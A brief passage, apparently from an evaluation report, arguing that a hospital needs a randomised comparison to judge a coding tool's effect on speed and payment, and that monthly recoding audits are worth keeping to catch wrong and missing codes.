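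Without a randomised comparison, the hospital could not tell how much of any later change in speed or payment the tool caused. If the hospital cannot manage even this version, the monthly recoding is the part to keep, because it can find both wrong and missing codes in real work.
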